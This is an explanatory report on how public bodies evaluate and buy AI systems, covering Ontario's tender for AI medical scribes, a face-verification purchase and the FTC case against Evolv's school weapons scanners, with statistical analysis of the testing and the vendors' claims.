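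Independent hospitals test their models least. In 2024, 41% of them had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, down from 44% a year earlier, compared with 76% of hospitals that belong to a larger system. For bias, the figures were 31% for independent hospitals and 62% for system members. Accuracy checks were also less common at government-owned hospitals (53%), rural hospitals (60%) and critical access hospitals (59%), which are small and mostly remote. Paige Nong, who led the study of the 2023 data, said that such hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that may have been designed for quite different patients. These hospitals would benefit most from testing models locally but have the fewest staff to do it. Hospitals that build their own models are also more likely to test them than hospitals that get models from their record vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals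 are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

In 2024, 80% of the leading record vendor's customers reported checking all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of hospitals that used another vendor. Yet more than 100 organisations were still running the first sepsis model the following year. They may have tested it and found it good enough for their patients, tested it and kept it on despite a poor result, or not tested it. The survey did not collect data on individual models, so its results do not show which of these happened.

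*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, a 2025 study of the same survey, uses a stricter measure. It scores each hospital from zero to three by how many of three checks (accuracy, bias, and monitoring after the model went live) the hospital made on most or all of its predictive models. This separates hospitals that checked accuracy once from those that kept monitoring, which matters when a model's performance can change as patients and habits do. The score covers only predictive models, so it does not show whether hospitals test the generative tools they are now adopting even faster.

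## Ontario's tender for AI medical note-takers

An AI scribe records a medical appointment, turns the speech into text and drafts the doctor's note. Doctors in Ontario had long asked for relief from paperwork, and in 2024 the provincial government began promoting these tools. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, then held a tender for a list of approved scribes. It examined the products much more closely than hospitals did when they simply switched on Epic's sepsis model. It scored bidders on 51 requirements and had clinicians check the scribes' notes. The clinicians found errors in the notes of all 20 scribes that made the list.

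The details became public through *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, which the Auditor General of Ontario, Shelley Spence, published on 12 May 2026. Her staff read the tender documents, the bids and the evaluators' comments but did not test any scribes themselves, so their findings concern what the buyer knew when it approved the vendors. The evaluators tested the scribes while they were still choosing vendors, although the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting where Spence spoke, places the test after the tender.

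### How the points worked

Supply Ontario designed the tender with the Ministry of Health, Ontario Health (a provincial agency) and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools. In the qualification stage, vendors attested that their scribes met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Those who did so moved on to a scoring stage, where they needed 371 of 530 points, or 70%, to be approved. Clinics would choose from the approved vendors, so Supply Ontario did not have to pick a winner.

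| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Security controls | 63 | 12% | 45 |
| Threat and privacy risk assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 |
| Independent security audit (SOC 2 Type 2) | 20 | 4% | 7 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
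| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Business, such as training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

Presence in Ontario, which covered matters such as who owned the vendor, where it had its headquarters and whether it had worked in the province, was worth eight times as many points as accurate notes. A vendor that accepted Supply Ontario's contract without asking for changes earned 53 points, more than two and a half times the maximum for accurate notes.

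No criterion had its own minimum score. A bidder could lose all 123 points for accuracy (20), bias controls (10) and the three security criteria (63, 10 and 20) and, with full marks elsewhere, still score 407, which was 36 points more than it needed.

Probably no real bidder had scores that lopsided, but accuracy also made little difference for ordinary ones. The average approved vendor scored 405 points. It would still have made the list with 377, after losing all 28 of its points for accuracy, bias controls, risk assessments and the independent security audit.

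A vendor with no presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else to pass, because local presence was worth 159 of the 530 points and the pass mark was 371. It would have failed if it lost a single point on pricing, however good its scribe was.

Governments often use purchasing for aims beyond price and quality, and Johnson and colleagues give the example of programmes that favour minority-owned businesses. Ontario could reasonably want to support local firms, or to deal with vendors that know its health system. But a vendor's location has no bearing on whether its notes name the right drug, and because the tender added all the points into a single total, points for location could make up for points lost on accuracy.

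### Two recordings

The 20 accuracy points came from one exercise. Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated appointments. The vendors ran them through their own systems without the evaluators watching, and sent back the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Clinicians from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes matched the conversations.

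Nine of the 20 approved scribes hallucinated. Some added steps that nobody had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Others wrote "no masses found" or that the patient was anxious, though neither had come up. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen left out key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of their two notes, and six did so in both, so 23 of the 40 notes were incomplete in this way.

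A test with only two recordings can expose a bad product. A scribe that named the wrong drug once in 1,000 appointments would have about a 0.2% chance of doing so in a two-appointment test, but 12 of the 20 scribes named the wrong drug. Their errors are not independent, because all the scribes had the same audio and one unclear drug name could have caused many of them. But eight scribes avoided the mistake, so a buyer could still have used it to tell the products apart.

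Two recordings cannot show that a scribe is safe. A scribe that makes a serious error in one appointment in ten has an 81% chance of producing two notes without one. To be reasonably sure that serious errors affect fewer than 1% of appointments, a buyer would need about 300 appointments in a row without one. The test also cannot give an error rate for ordinary practice, because the two conversations may have been harder or easier than most and could cover very few of the accents, noisy rooms and complicated patients found in a clinic. A small test can still reveal failures, however, and Supply Ontario's found many.

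Letting vendors work unobserved could only have made their results look better. As Spence pointed out, they could have processed a recording several times or altered the output. A scribe that gets a conversation wrong three times in ten will almost certainly produce at least one correct note in five attempts. Many vendors evidently didn't select or correct their notes this way, since anyone who compared the note with the recording would have noticed the wrong drug. Spence recommended live demonstrations, which Supply Ontario agreed to consider, although vendors can rehearse those too.

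All 20 vendors had passed the qualification stage by attesting, among other things, that their scribes produced comprehensive notes. The test contradicted that attestation for at least 17 of them, but it could only reduce their score out of 20. Unlike the hospitals using Epic's model, Supply Ontario had direct evidence of failure on its own test cases, but its scoring rules gave that evidence almost no influence on the outcome.

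Medical regulators were unlikely to make up for this. A participant at the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting noted that AI scribes generally fall outside Health Canada's rules for medical devices, whereas England's health service tells its organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices.

### From a vendor's word to an official assurance

Supply Ontario handled security in much the same way. All 20 approved vendors declared that they had the necessary paperwork, but 11 submitted no independent security audit or certification. Five submitted neither a threat risk assessment, which identifies weaknesses an attacker could use, nor a privacy impact assessment. The tender required bidders to provide their security documents or a timeline for supplying them, and Spence found gaps in how Supply Ontario enforced this.

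When a vendor did submit an audit report, the evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether it listed any exceptions, but not whether the audit had covered the risks specific to AI. They also took the vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada. To earn the points for bias controls, a vendor had to describe its processes for preventing bias, but Supply Ontario did not ask for test results. Spence was concerned that a scribe might misunderstand people with certain accents.

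*Tender-20123*, Supply Ontario's public web page for the list of approved scribes, says that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification", but according to the audit, most of the original 20 had provided none when Supply Ontario approved them. The page also describes the clinical, privacy and security criteria but omits presence in Ontario, which counted for more in the scoring than any of them. OntarioMD tells clinicians that the list "removes the guesswork" in choosing a scribe. Family doctors therefore received vendors' unchecked claims as assurances from a public agency.

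Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, consider this the audit's most important finding, ahead of the hallucinations that made headlines. In *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, published in Healthy Debate, they argue that the key reform is independent verification by Supply Ontario or an outside body. Doctors can still do their own checks, but a doctor in a small clinic is even less likely than Supply Ontario to see a vendor's security audit.

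In *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news*, published in June 2026, Giancola and Vescera found a problem with one of the approved products through simple checks. The website of the product, ADGScribe, carried glowing reviews from two doctors, with photographs. The reporters searched the public registers of every province and the Yukon, asked the regulators in the other two territories, and found no doctor registered under either name. They also found the same photographs elsewhere online with different names and occupations. The company did not answer their questions. Spence's report does not name the vendors she reviewed, but ADGScribe was on the list of 20 in June 2025 and is still on it. If the approval process had tested vendors' claims, it might still not have checked the testimonials, but they would have mattered less.

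Supply Ontario says that all its scribe contracts now require an independent security audit report every year. It has also agreed to ask bidders in future AI tenders for the results of bias testing.

### A face-matching test on 214 people

Spence's office found that the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement had similarly trusted a vendor's evidence when it bought the Document Verification Service from the Canadian payments company Interac. The system will let Ontarians prove who they are online. A user takes a live video, smiling or moving their face to show that they are a real person, and the system matches the face. People may eventually need it to reach services such as social assistance online, so a false rejection could delay someone's benefits.

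The ministry relied on two test reports that the vendor supplied. The November 2022 report covered 214 people and described that group as "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canadians. The February 2023 report covered the part of the system that detects fakes, such as someone holding up a photograph, and included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

A sample of 214 people can give a fair idea of the overall error rate, but not of the rate for a small minority. Suppose 11 of them (5%) belonged to one ethnic group, and the system wrongly rejected one in ten members of that group. There would be a 31% chance that it accepted all 11 and the test showed no errors for the group.

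Under Ontario's AI directive, ministries were supposed to buy systems trained and tested on representative data. The ministry did not challenge the reports, and when the audit ended in November 2025 it had no plan for better tests or for monitoring bias after launch. The failure was the buyer's, because this vendor had not hidden anything. One US city described in interviews by Johnson and colleagues made better use of a similar disclosure. A drone company told the city where its drones were inaccurate, and the city wrote its rules to keep them out of those places.

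The ministry has since said it is introducing the service in phases, testing it with diverse users and letting people verify their identity in person instead. Spence's office has not yet checked those statements.

### "Doctors make any final decisions"

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, defended the scribes on the day the audit came out. According to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026), he said that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors had occurred in testing, not in real use. In a Canadian Press story carried by the radio station CJME, he also said that the software was still under review and not in use with doctors. Spence replied that her own doctor had used a scribe at her recent appointment. The approvals had taken effect on 27 April 2025, more than a year earlier, so doctors could already buy the products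 that had failed the test, though perhaps in newer versions.

His point about doctors is a better argument, and many doctors share it. Wendy Glauser collected their views in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026). Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, compared scribes to dictation, which doctors have always had to proofread. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared them to a medical student who writes up the visit for the doctor to correct. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, described correcting his scribe when it wrote that a patient from Iran came from Iraq, and that a patient who had two drinks a week did not drink. Some doctors now repeat key details aloud or spell out drug names to help the software.

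Checking the notes works less well for the most common error in Ontario's test, which was missing information. A doctor can spot a wrong drug or an invented blood test by reading the note, but has to remember the conversation to notice an omission. One of the main attractions of a scribe is that the doctor doesn't have to keep track of the conversation. OntarioMD issued guidance telling doctors to check the notes, but the scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had. Supply Ontario has agreed to look into whether future tenders could require this confirmation.

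Checking also takes up some of the time the scribe saves. Crawford said doctors were saving about five hours a week, and the Canadian Press quoted him as saying five to seven. Glauser cites a study of five US academic medical centres that found a saving of 16 minutes for every eight hours of patient care, or 80 minutes over a 40-hour week. Ontario's family doctors may save more time than American specialists, but the minister's five hours is nearly four times the study's figure, and neither news report gives a source for it.

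A spokesperson for the health minister told Giancola and Vescera that about 5,000 physicians in the province used a scribe and that there were no known reports of patient harm. With that many users, frequent and obvious harm would probably have been noticed, but subtler harm might not have been. A note that leaves out a patient's depression looks complete to the next doctor, and if the patient later gets the wrong treatment, few people would think to blame the note.

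Spence recommended that Supply Ontario give more weight to security, accuracy and bias in future AI tenders, and set minimum scores for them. The agency rejected the heavier weights, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together gave the three enough weight. A mandatory requirement outweighs any number of points, but only if somebody checks that the bidder meets it, and in this tender the agency relied mainly on attestations.

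Supply Ontario accepted the minimum scores, which matter more than heavier weights. With a pass mark of 70%, a criterion has to be worth more than 30% of the points before a zero on it guarantees failure. Tripling the 20 points for accuracy would have left it far below that share, whereas a minimum works at any weight. The minimum is hard to set, however. Excluding every scribe that recorded the wrong drug would have left at most eight vendors on the list, and excluding every scribe that made any of the errors the clinicians found would have left none. Supply Ontario could then have asked vendors to fix the errors and take a new test, but that would have delayed a programme that doctors wanted.

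### Old tests, new products

Several critics said the audit was out of date when it appeared. Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, said in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that it was not news that scribes from 2024 hallucinated. He said newer systems were better, every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes, and the audit did not look at how doctors use scribes now. Li also said the tests dated from 2024 and that accuracy had improved a great deal since.

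They are probably right that today's scribes make fewer errors, and the audit's figures should not be read as current rates. But the same argument undermines the approvals, which run until April 2028 with an option to extend for another year. Supply Ontario based them on notes written by versions that doctors may no longer be using. Neither the agency's replies to the audit nor the August summary of Spence's talk mentions a repeat of the test. The list has meanwhile grown from 20 vendors to 29.

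There is little other evidence on accuracy. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and got better results than Ontario's test. The researchers rated the notes from three products excellent and those from the other three good, and found no errors in names or numbers. But all six products left out information, which was also the most common failing in Ontario.

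Canada Health Infoway, a national body that promotes digital health, later built on Ontario's work and changed some of the method. It offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free year's use of a scribe from a pre-qualified list. Its expert advisers set the requirements and took part in testing and live demonstrations, so that provinces would not each have to repeat the work. More than 10,000 clinicians signed up within two weeks, and they have since used the scribes in over 11.5 million appointments.

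According to the C.D. Howe Institute, an independent evaluation found that about 90% of the clinicians thought the tool valuable and about 80% felt much less mental strain. Roughly three quarters reported saving time, and about half of those used that time for other paperwork or clinical tasks. Clinicians are the best judges of their own strain and workload, but they are less able to judge how much their notes leave out. None of the results the institute lists measures these omissions.

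After two years and again after five, Spence's office checks whether the government has acted on its recommendations. The first check is due around May 2028, just after the scribe arrangement's initial term ends.

### Tenders and the ways around them

Ontario had an advantage over most of the US cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues, where vendors often refused to answer basic questions. Ontario's bidders wanted to be on the list, so they processed the recordings as asked and handed over notes that made them look bad. But no rule required the province to take that evidence into account when choosing vendors.

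In both Ontario and the cities, the people best placed to judge a product often could not stop a purchase. Ontario's clinicians controlled 20 points out of 530, and in some of the cities, staff who reviewed AI systems could only advise. Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review outside the scoring of bids. An employee who wants an AI tool applies to IT specialists, who assess its risks and can ask the vendor for changes. Some cities then put high-risk systems under extra rules, such as regular monitoring. Where city policy requires the reviewer's approval, the reviewer can block a purchase, which Ontario's clinicians could not do. The data officer who turned down a vendor over "proprietary" performance figures had this power.

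A separate review can also cover AI acquired without a tender, which is how the cities got most of theirs. Most proposals for reform add questions to tender documents, so they miss free subscriptions, donations and small card payments. One city runs all its purchases through a single online system, and its staff are fairly confident they will catch any AI product there. Another reviews donated tools as if it were paying for them. Johnson and colleagues cite New Orleans as a warning, because Palantir gave the city its predictive policing software as philanthropy.

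Ontario's clinics and hospitals can buy scribes that are not on the tender's list. In September 2024, before the list existed, an unapproved transcription tool that a former staff member had used at an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting where staff discussed patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former employees. The breach is good evidence for Falk's warning that doctors will go back to consumer tools if governments make approved ones hard to get. A flawed list may well be safer than no list, at least for privacy, if it steers doctors away from products that nobody has examined.

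A list like this lets each clinic skip its own evaluation, much as a US city does when it piggybacks on another city's contract. This can be efficient, since thousands of small clinics could never test 20 scribes each. But every clinic that relies on the list is exposed to any problem the central buyer missed. France Gélinas, the opposition's health critic, wants Supply Ontario to restart the process and make all the approved vendors apply again.

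The agency's next big health project is a single electronic medical record system for primary care across the province. Raza and Spithoff want the agency to require independent verification before that tender begins, because the system could hold patient records from every clinic and would be far harder to replace than a scribe.

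## Schools and Evolv's weapons scanners

In 2022 a school district that wanted a weapons scanner could read a public test report in which the Evolv Express scored 2.84 out of 3. That year the BBC's *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* revealed a longer, confidential version, in which the testers recorded that the scanner had missed 42% of large knives. Ontario's evaluators saw their bidders' bad results but gave them little weight, while a school board that relied on Evolv's public report would not have known there were any bad results.

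Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells its Express scanner to schools, stadiums and hospitals as a replacement for metal detectors. Schools make up about half of its business. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused the company of deceiving its customers. By then, according to the FTC, more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

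### How the scanner works

People walk through an Express scanner without stopping, taking off their bags or emptying their pockets. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to register the size, shape and composition of the objects a person is carrying. Software compares the readings with "signatures", Evolv's term for the patterns of known weapons, and raises an alert when the match is close enough. A staff member then stops the person and looks for the object.

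An ordinary metal detector beeps at any sizeable piece of metal, whereas Evolv designed Express to alert on a gun and ignore a laptop. In a passage that the lawyer Yaron Dori quotes, the FTC called the difference "solely a marketing distinction", because Express detects only metal and harmless metal objects can set it off. That seems too harsh, since a scanner that sorts metal objects even moderately well does something an ordinary metal detector can't. A buyer therefore needs to know how well it sorts them.

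How many weapons Evolv's scanner catches depends on a sensitivity setting that the customer controls, which works like the alert threshold of a sepsis model. A higher setting catches more weapons but also stops more people who have none. Knives are probably harder to detect than guns because a blade is a thin strip of steel, and many ordinary items in a school bag contain similar strips.

### What Evolv told schools

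According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that Express would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items without anyone having to empty a pocket or bag. It also claimed that Express was faster and more accurate than a metal detector, gave fewer false alarms and cut labour costs by 70%, because schools would need fewer staff at the door. In 2021 Peter George, then chief executive, said Evolv had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". Its homepage advertised "Weapons-Free Zones".

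Some of these claims could be roughly true at one sensitivity setting and others at a different one. A scanner on a low setting may well save labour because staff stop few people, but it can't also find every knife. A district that heard all the claims together had no way to tell which of the promised benefits it would have to give up.

### A stabbing in Utica

The school board in Utica, New York, spent $3.7 million on Evolv's system for 13 schools in March 2022, according to the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. On 31 October a student at Proctor High School stabbed another, Ehni Ler Htoo, in the head, neck, back and hand. Someone at the school who had seen the security footage told the BBC that the attacker had walked through the scanners with the knife. The FTC gives the knife's length as seven inches and the BBC as more than nine, perhaps because one figure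 covers only the blade.

Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. This must mean that half of the people without a weapon set off an alarm, not that half of all alarms were false, because a scanner whose alarms were right half the time would be remarkably good. In a school of 1,000 students, staff would have to check about 500 of them every morning. At 30 seconds each, the checks would take more than four hours of staff time.

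Brian Nolan, the acting superintendent, told the BBC that the district's own investigation had found the system "was not designed to detect knives". Proctor High replaced it with ten metal detectors. The other 12 schools kept their scanners because the district could not afford to replace them. Staff there later found three more knives on students, one seven inches long. They found each knife after somebody reported the student, who then said the scanner had not reacted.

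Nolan also told Education Week (2023) about a police officer, a student's parent, who had reportedly walked through a scanner with his service weapon. Nolan thought the system might stop someone with a bomb or a rifle, but said that high school students mostly carry knives. Utica learned of these misses only through an injury, tips and a story a staff member passed on.

In 2023 Evolv added a more sensitive setting meant to catch more knives. The company warned that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to install conveyor belts so that staff could divert laptops and other harmless items by hand. The FTC's press release wrongly describes the new setting as a way to reduce false alarms, and Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing* repeats the mistake.

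Htoo sued Evolv. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that his lawyers accuse the company of deceiving the district about what the scanner could do and of failing to train staff and police to use it. Much of their case concerns the test report that Evolv had promoted as independent.

### The tests Evolv cited

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), at the University of Southern Mississippi, ran that test in 2021 at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Security practitioners walked weapons through the scanner and rated it on a list of criteria. According to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, the public report had 25 pages and the private one had 52. Somebody mistakenly released the private report to IPVM, a trade publication on security equipment that had filed a public records request.

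The full results were good for most guns, many of which the scanner caught every time. It caught 92% of micro-compact pistols, with two misses by NBC Chicago's count. It scored 1.3 out of 3 on knives. The BBC reports that Express missed 42% of large knives in 24 walk-throughs, or ten misses. With so few passes, the true detection rate for large knives could easily lie anywhere between 40% and 75%, which is far short of "all weapons". IPVM puts the overall detection rate for knives at 53% and says that the scanner never caught some types.

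IPVM explains that a scanner with these results could score 2.84 because the public figure was an average of all the criteria, weighted equally. Express earned full marks for emailing a summary after it detected a weapon, letting users see its settings and showing a red icon when the connection failed, and each of these counted as much as finding knives. The eight weapon tests were published only as a combined score of 2.7, so if knives scored 1.3, the other seven must have averaged about 2.9. Ontario's scribe tender had the same flaw.

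The test was also a poor match for schools because it used stadium conditions, where the main fear is a gun and few visitors bring a laptop. NCS4 did not test laptops, umbrellas or other large harmless items, which cause most of the trouble schools have with the scanner. An early draft warned that such objects "will produce false alerts", but "will" was changed to "may" in the published version after an Evolv vice president suggested a change.

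Evolv told customers that the test was "third party validation" by "a trusted, fully independent third party", but emails show that its employees edited more than a dozen drafts. In one draft, an employee deleted the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". An evaluator's comment that Express could not detect metals without iron, such as aluminium and lead, was also removed after Evolv objected.

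NCS4 replied that Evolv had never edited the report directly. It said the marked-up drafts were a way to collect feedback, the evaluators approved every change to their comments, and nobody altered a score. Evolv said much the same. This may all be accurate, and the private version kept the bad score for knives. But the evaluators had recommended "full transparency to potential customers", and the public version omitted both the score and the recommendation. NCS4's director, Stacey Hall, also said its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities", which contradicts Evolv's advertising.

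Evolv defends the secrecy on security grounds, because a public list of the knives that pass would help anyone who wanted to bring one in. The company says it shares the scanner's limits privately with security professionals, who could read the full report after signing a confidentiality agreement. The argument has some merit as a reason to withhold details, and the BBC also withheld the types of knife that got through, but it doesn't justify claiming to detect everything. Evolv could have told the public that Express misses some large knives without naming them. School board members vote on these contracts in public, and a confidential report does little to help parents who want to question the purchase.

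Evolv also claimed in a press release of 20 February 2024 that testers including the UK government's National Protective Security Authority had concluded that Express was "highly effective" at detecting firearms and many other weapons. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that the BBC found the authority does not do this kind of testing. Evolv then changed the wording to say that an independent British company had "tested and validated" the scanner to the authority's standards. That company, Metrix NDT, had tested the scanner but told the BBC that it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system", according to Silicon UK. A buyer without technical expertise could have caught both errors by contacting the testers.

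### One alert in 270

For *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman used a public records request to obtain a detailed record of Express in daily use in Dorchester County, Maryland. Hunterbrook Capital, a fund affiliated with their publisher, Hunterbrook Media, held Evolv shares when the article appeared in late 2024 and stood to gain if the article raised the share price. The charitable foundation of a co-founder of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm and large Evolv shareholder, had also invested in Hunterbrook. The article is favorable to Evolv, but the Dorchester figures are not especially flattering.

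Over seven months the county's scanners made 145,460 scans and flagged 33,515 (23%). Staff confirmed 123 weapons, including firearms and knives. About one alert in 270 was for a weapon, a positive predictive value of 0.4%. If the period had about 140 school days, staff dealt with about 240 alerts a day and found slightly less than one weapon a day.

Part of the reason is that weapons were rare, with one confirmed for every 1,180 or so scans. A scanner that caught the same 123 weapons and stopped only 1% of harmless people would still have given about 12 false alarms for each weapon. If each check takes 30 seconds, staff spent a little over two hours on checks for each weapon they found, which a district may think reasonable. It is more damaging that 23% of harmless scans set off the scanner, because Evolv had promised that it would ignore harmless items.

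The records don't show how many weapons got through, because nobody searched the 111,945 people who passed without an alert. The table shows how well the scanners would have performed if they had missed no weapons, as many as they caught, or a thousand.

| Weapons missed | Share of weapons caught (sensitivity) | Share of harmless scans with no alert (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 77.0% |
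| 123 | 50% | 77.0% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 76.9% |

All three rows fit Dorchester's records equally well. The county can be confident that about 77% of harmless scans passed without an alert, but its data are consistent with almost any rate of missed weapons. A longer record would not narrow that range, because each new month would have the same gap.

Searching a sample of unflagged people would be a slow way to learn how many weapons the scanners miss. If the scanners had missed 100 weapons, staff who searched 1,000 unflagged students would find about one on average and would have a 41% chance of finding none.

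Staged tests are much cheaper. A member of staff carries a knife through the scanner on an ankle, in a coat or in a full school bag, and notes whether it alerts. The schools would have to use the sensitivity setting they planned to run every morning, and also count the alerts on ordinary bags at that setting. If Express catches 58% of large knives, as it did in the stadium, the chance that it catches ten out of ten is about 0.4%. With a few knives and a free afternoon, a district could have found out before signing that the scanner misses knives, which Utica learned from a stabbing. Hospitals can't test a sepsis model this way, because they can't send staged patients through it.

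### What the FTC alleged and what it won

The FTC had been investigating since October 2023, according to StateScoop. Its complaint contained two counts, both under the federal ban on deceptive practices. The first alleged that Evolv's claims about Express were false or unsupported. According to the FTC, Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and at the settings where it did better, false alarms rose to as much as 50%. The second alleged that Evolv had failed to disclose that it helped design the NCS4 test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored luncheons at NCS4's conferences.

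Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and it paid no fine. The company says the FTC did not challenge the "core efficacy" of its products, only some past marketing. This is partly right, because the order doesn't restrict sales of the scanner, but the complaint was largely about how well the scanner works.

A judge signed the order on 5 December 2024. As the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out, it covers ten kinds of claim, including claims about:

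- detecting weapons and ignoring harmless items, with or without emptying pockets and bags
- accuracy, false alarms, speed and labour costs, including comparisons with metal detectors
- tests and their results
- the use of AI, and any other important aspect of a product's performance

Evolv may still make claims about these subjects, although NBC Chicago's summary gives the impression that it can't. The claims must not be misleading, and Evolv must already hold "competent and reliable evidence" for them. The order defines this as work that qualified people have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Evolv has to keep copies of its advertising and show its records to the FTC on request. The order does not require Evolv to publish the evidence or give it to schools, so a district that wants to see test results still has to ask.

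The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, which usually run for several years and have no exit clause. Schools and districts qualified if they had signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, and they had 60 days from receiving a notice to decide. A school that cancelled would owe nothing for the remaining term, but it would get back none of what it had already paid. The order excluded any customer that had:

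- run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying
- bought 15 or more units
- added units more than 45 days after first using the scanner in a school

The FTC's documents give no reasons for these exclusions. Presumably the agency assumed that a district that had run a pilot or bought again knew what it was getting. A pilot teaches a district a lot about false alarms and queues. But unless staff carry test weapons through the scanners, a month-long pilot is no better at exposing missed knives than Dorchester's seven months of records, so having run one is a weak reason to exclude a district. The size limit is harder to explain, since a large order doesn't show that the buyer tested anything.

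Utica itself may have been outside the order. The BBC dates its purchase to March 2022, and the window opened on 1 April.

All five commissioners voted to file the case, but Melissa Holyoak objected to giving schools the right to cancel their contracts. The FTC had sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to seek injunctions. In 2021 the Supreme Court held unanimously, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that this section does not let the agency recover money for consumers. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that the order rewrote contracts and gave schools what amounted to a refund, because Evolv could otherwise have collected the fees for the whole term. Section 19(b) does let the agency undo contracts, but the FTC had not sued under it.

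Ferguson, another commissioner, thought the order was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority but inside it. He argued that undoing a contract means putting both sides back where they started, which would include repaying the schools. This order only stopped Evolv from collecting future fees under contracts it had allegedly won by deception, so he considered it an ordinary injunction. Holyoak answered with the example of a car buyer whom a dealer tricks into an extended warranty, and doubted that the Supreme Court would let the FTC cancel that purchase. Evolv had agreed to the terms, so no court had to decide which commissioner was right. A vendor that challenges such an order in court might win on this point, so the right to cancel is an uncertain protection for other schools.

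### Who cancelled

According to Evolv (2025), 65 education customers with 237 scanners were eligible to cancel their contracts, and five did. Those five had 24 scanners and contracts worth about $445,000 a year. Four of the 60 that stayed bought ten more scanners between them. These are the company's own figures. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Technology provides several business updates* reported that the eligible contracts brought in about $3.9 million a year, which Evolv put at roughly 4% of its recurring revenue.

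Evolv presented the 92% who stayed as a sign of the scanner's value to schools. It does suggest that few of them were angry. But the notice, whose wording the court set, said only that the FTC considered some of Evolv's marketing misleading, without identifying the claims or giving test results. Schools that did nothing kept their contracts, while any that cancelled had to find money for something else or explain to parents why the doors had no screening. Utica's superintendent said publicly that the scanner "truly, truly does not find knives", but his district was still using it in 12 schools in 2023. It would have counted as a satisfied customer if satisfaction were measured by retained contracts.

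Other districts signed up during the investigation. Baltimore's school system agreed to a four-year, $5.46 million deal in 2024, according to Government Technology. The deal came too late to qualify for the right to cancel.

### What satisfied districts can judge

Most of the school officials whom Cera and Koppelman quote were pleased with Express, and some of their reasons are good, including that the scanner finds guns. In one week of November 2024 it flagged guns that students were carrying into schools in Illinois, Kentucky and Pittsburgh, though staff in Pittsburgh failed to take the weapon away. KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026) describes a November 2026 case in Texas in which a student faced charges after the Evolv system detected a firearm. These cases are consistent with the stadium test, in which the scanner was best at detecting guns. Each is a clear gain for a school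 that had no screening before.

A school choosing between Express and a metal detector learns less from them, because a metal detector would almost certainly have found the same guns. Express's advantage for that school is speed, and users' opinions are good evidence of it because anyone who stands in the queue can judge it. In Alexandria, Virginia, the district surveyed nearly 1,900 students, parents, staff and residents after a pilot, and 84% disagreed that screening took too long. Bryan DalPorto, security director for the schools in Niagara Falls, New York, likes that Express shows where on the body the object is, whereas metal detectors "just beep".

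Users are less able to judge safety. In the same Alexandria survey, 50% agreed that the pilot had made schools safer and 27% disagreed, while 47% wanted to keep the scanners and 33% did not. Those answers reflect how safe people felt. A scanner that gave few false alarms but missed every knife would have scored just as well until somebody used a knife.

The most persuasive evidence is that incidents fell. Alexandria reported 71% fewer weapons incidents in its secondary schools during the pilot. In the first year of scanning in Prince William County, Virginia, the scanners detected no firearms and the number of other weapons fell by 72%. Officials say students leave weapons at home because they expect to be caught. This is plausible, and even an inaccurate scanner can deter students who believe it works.

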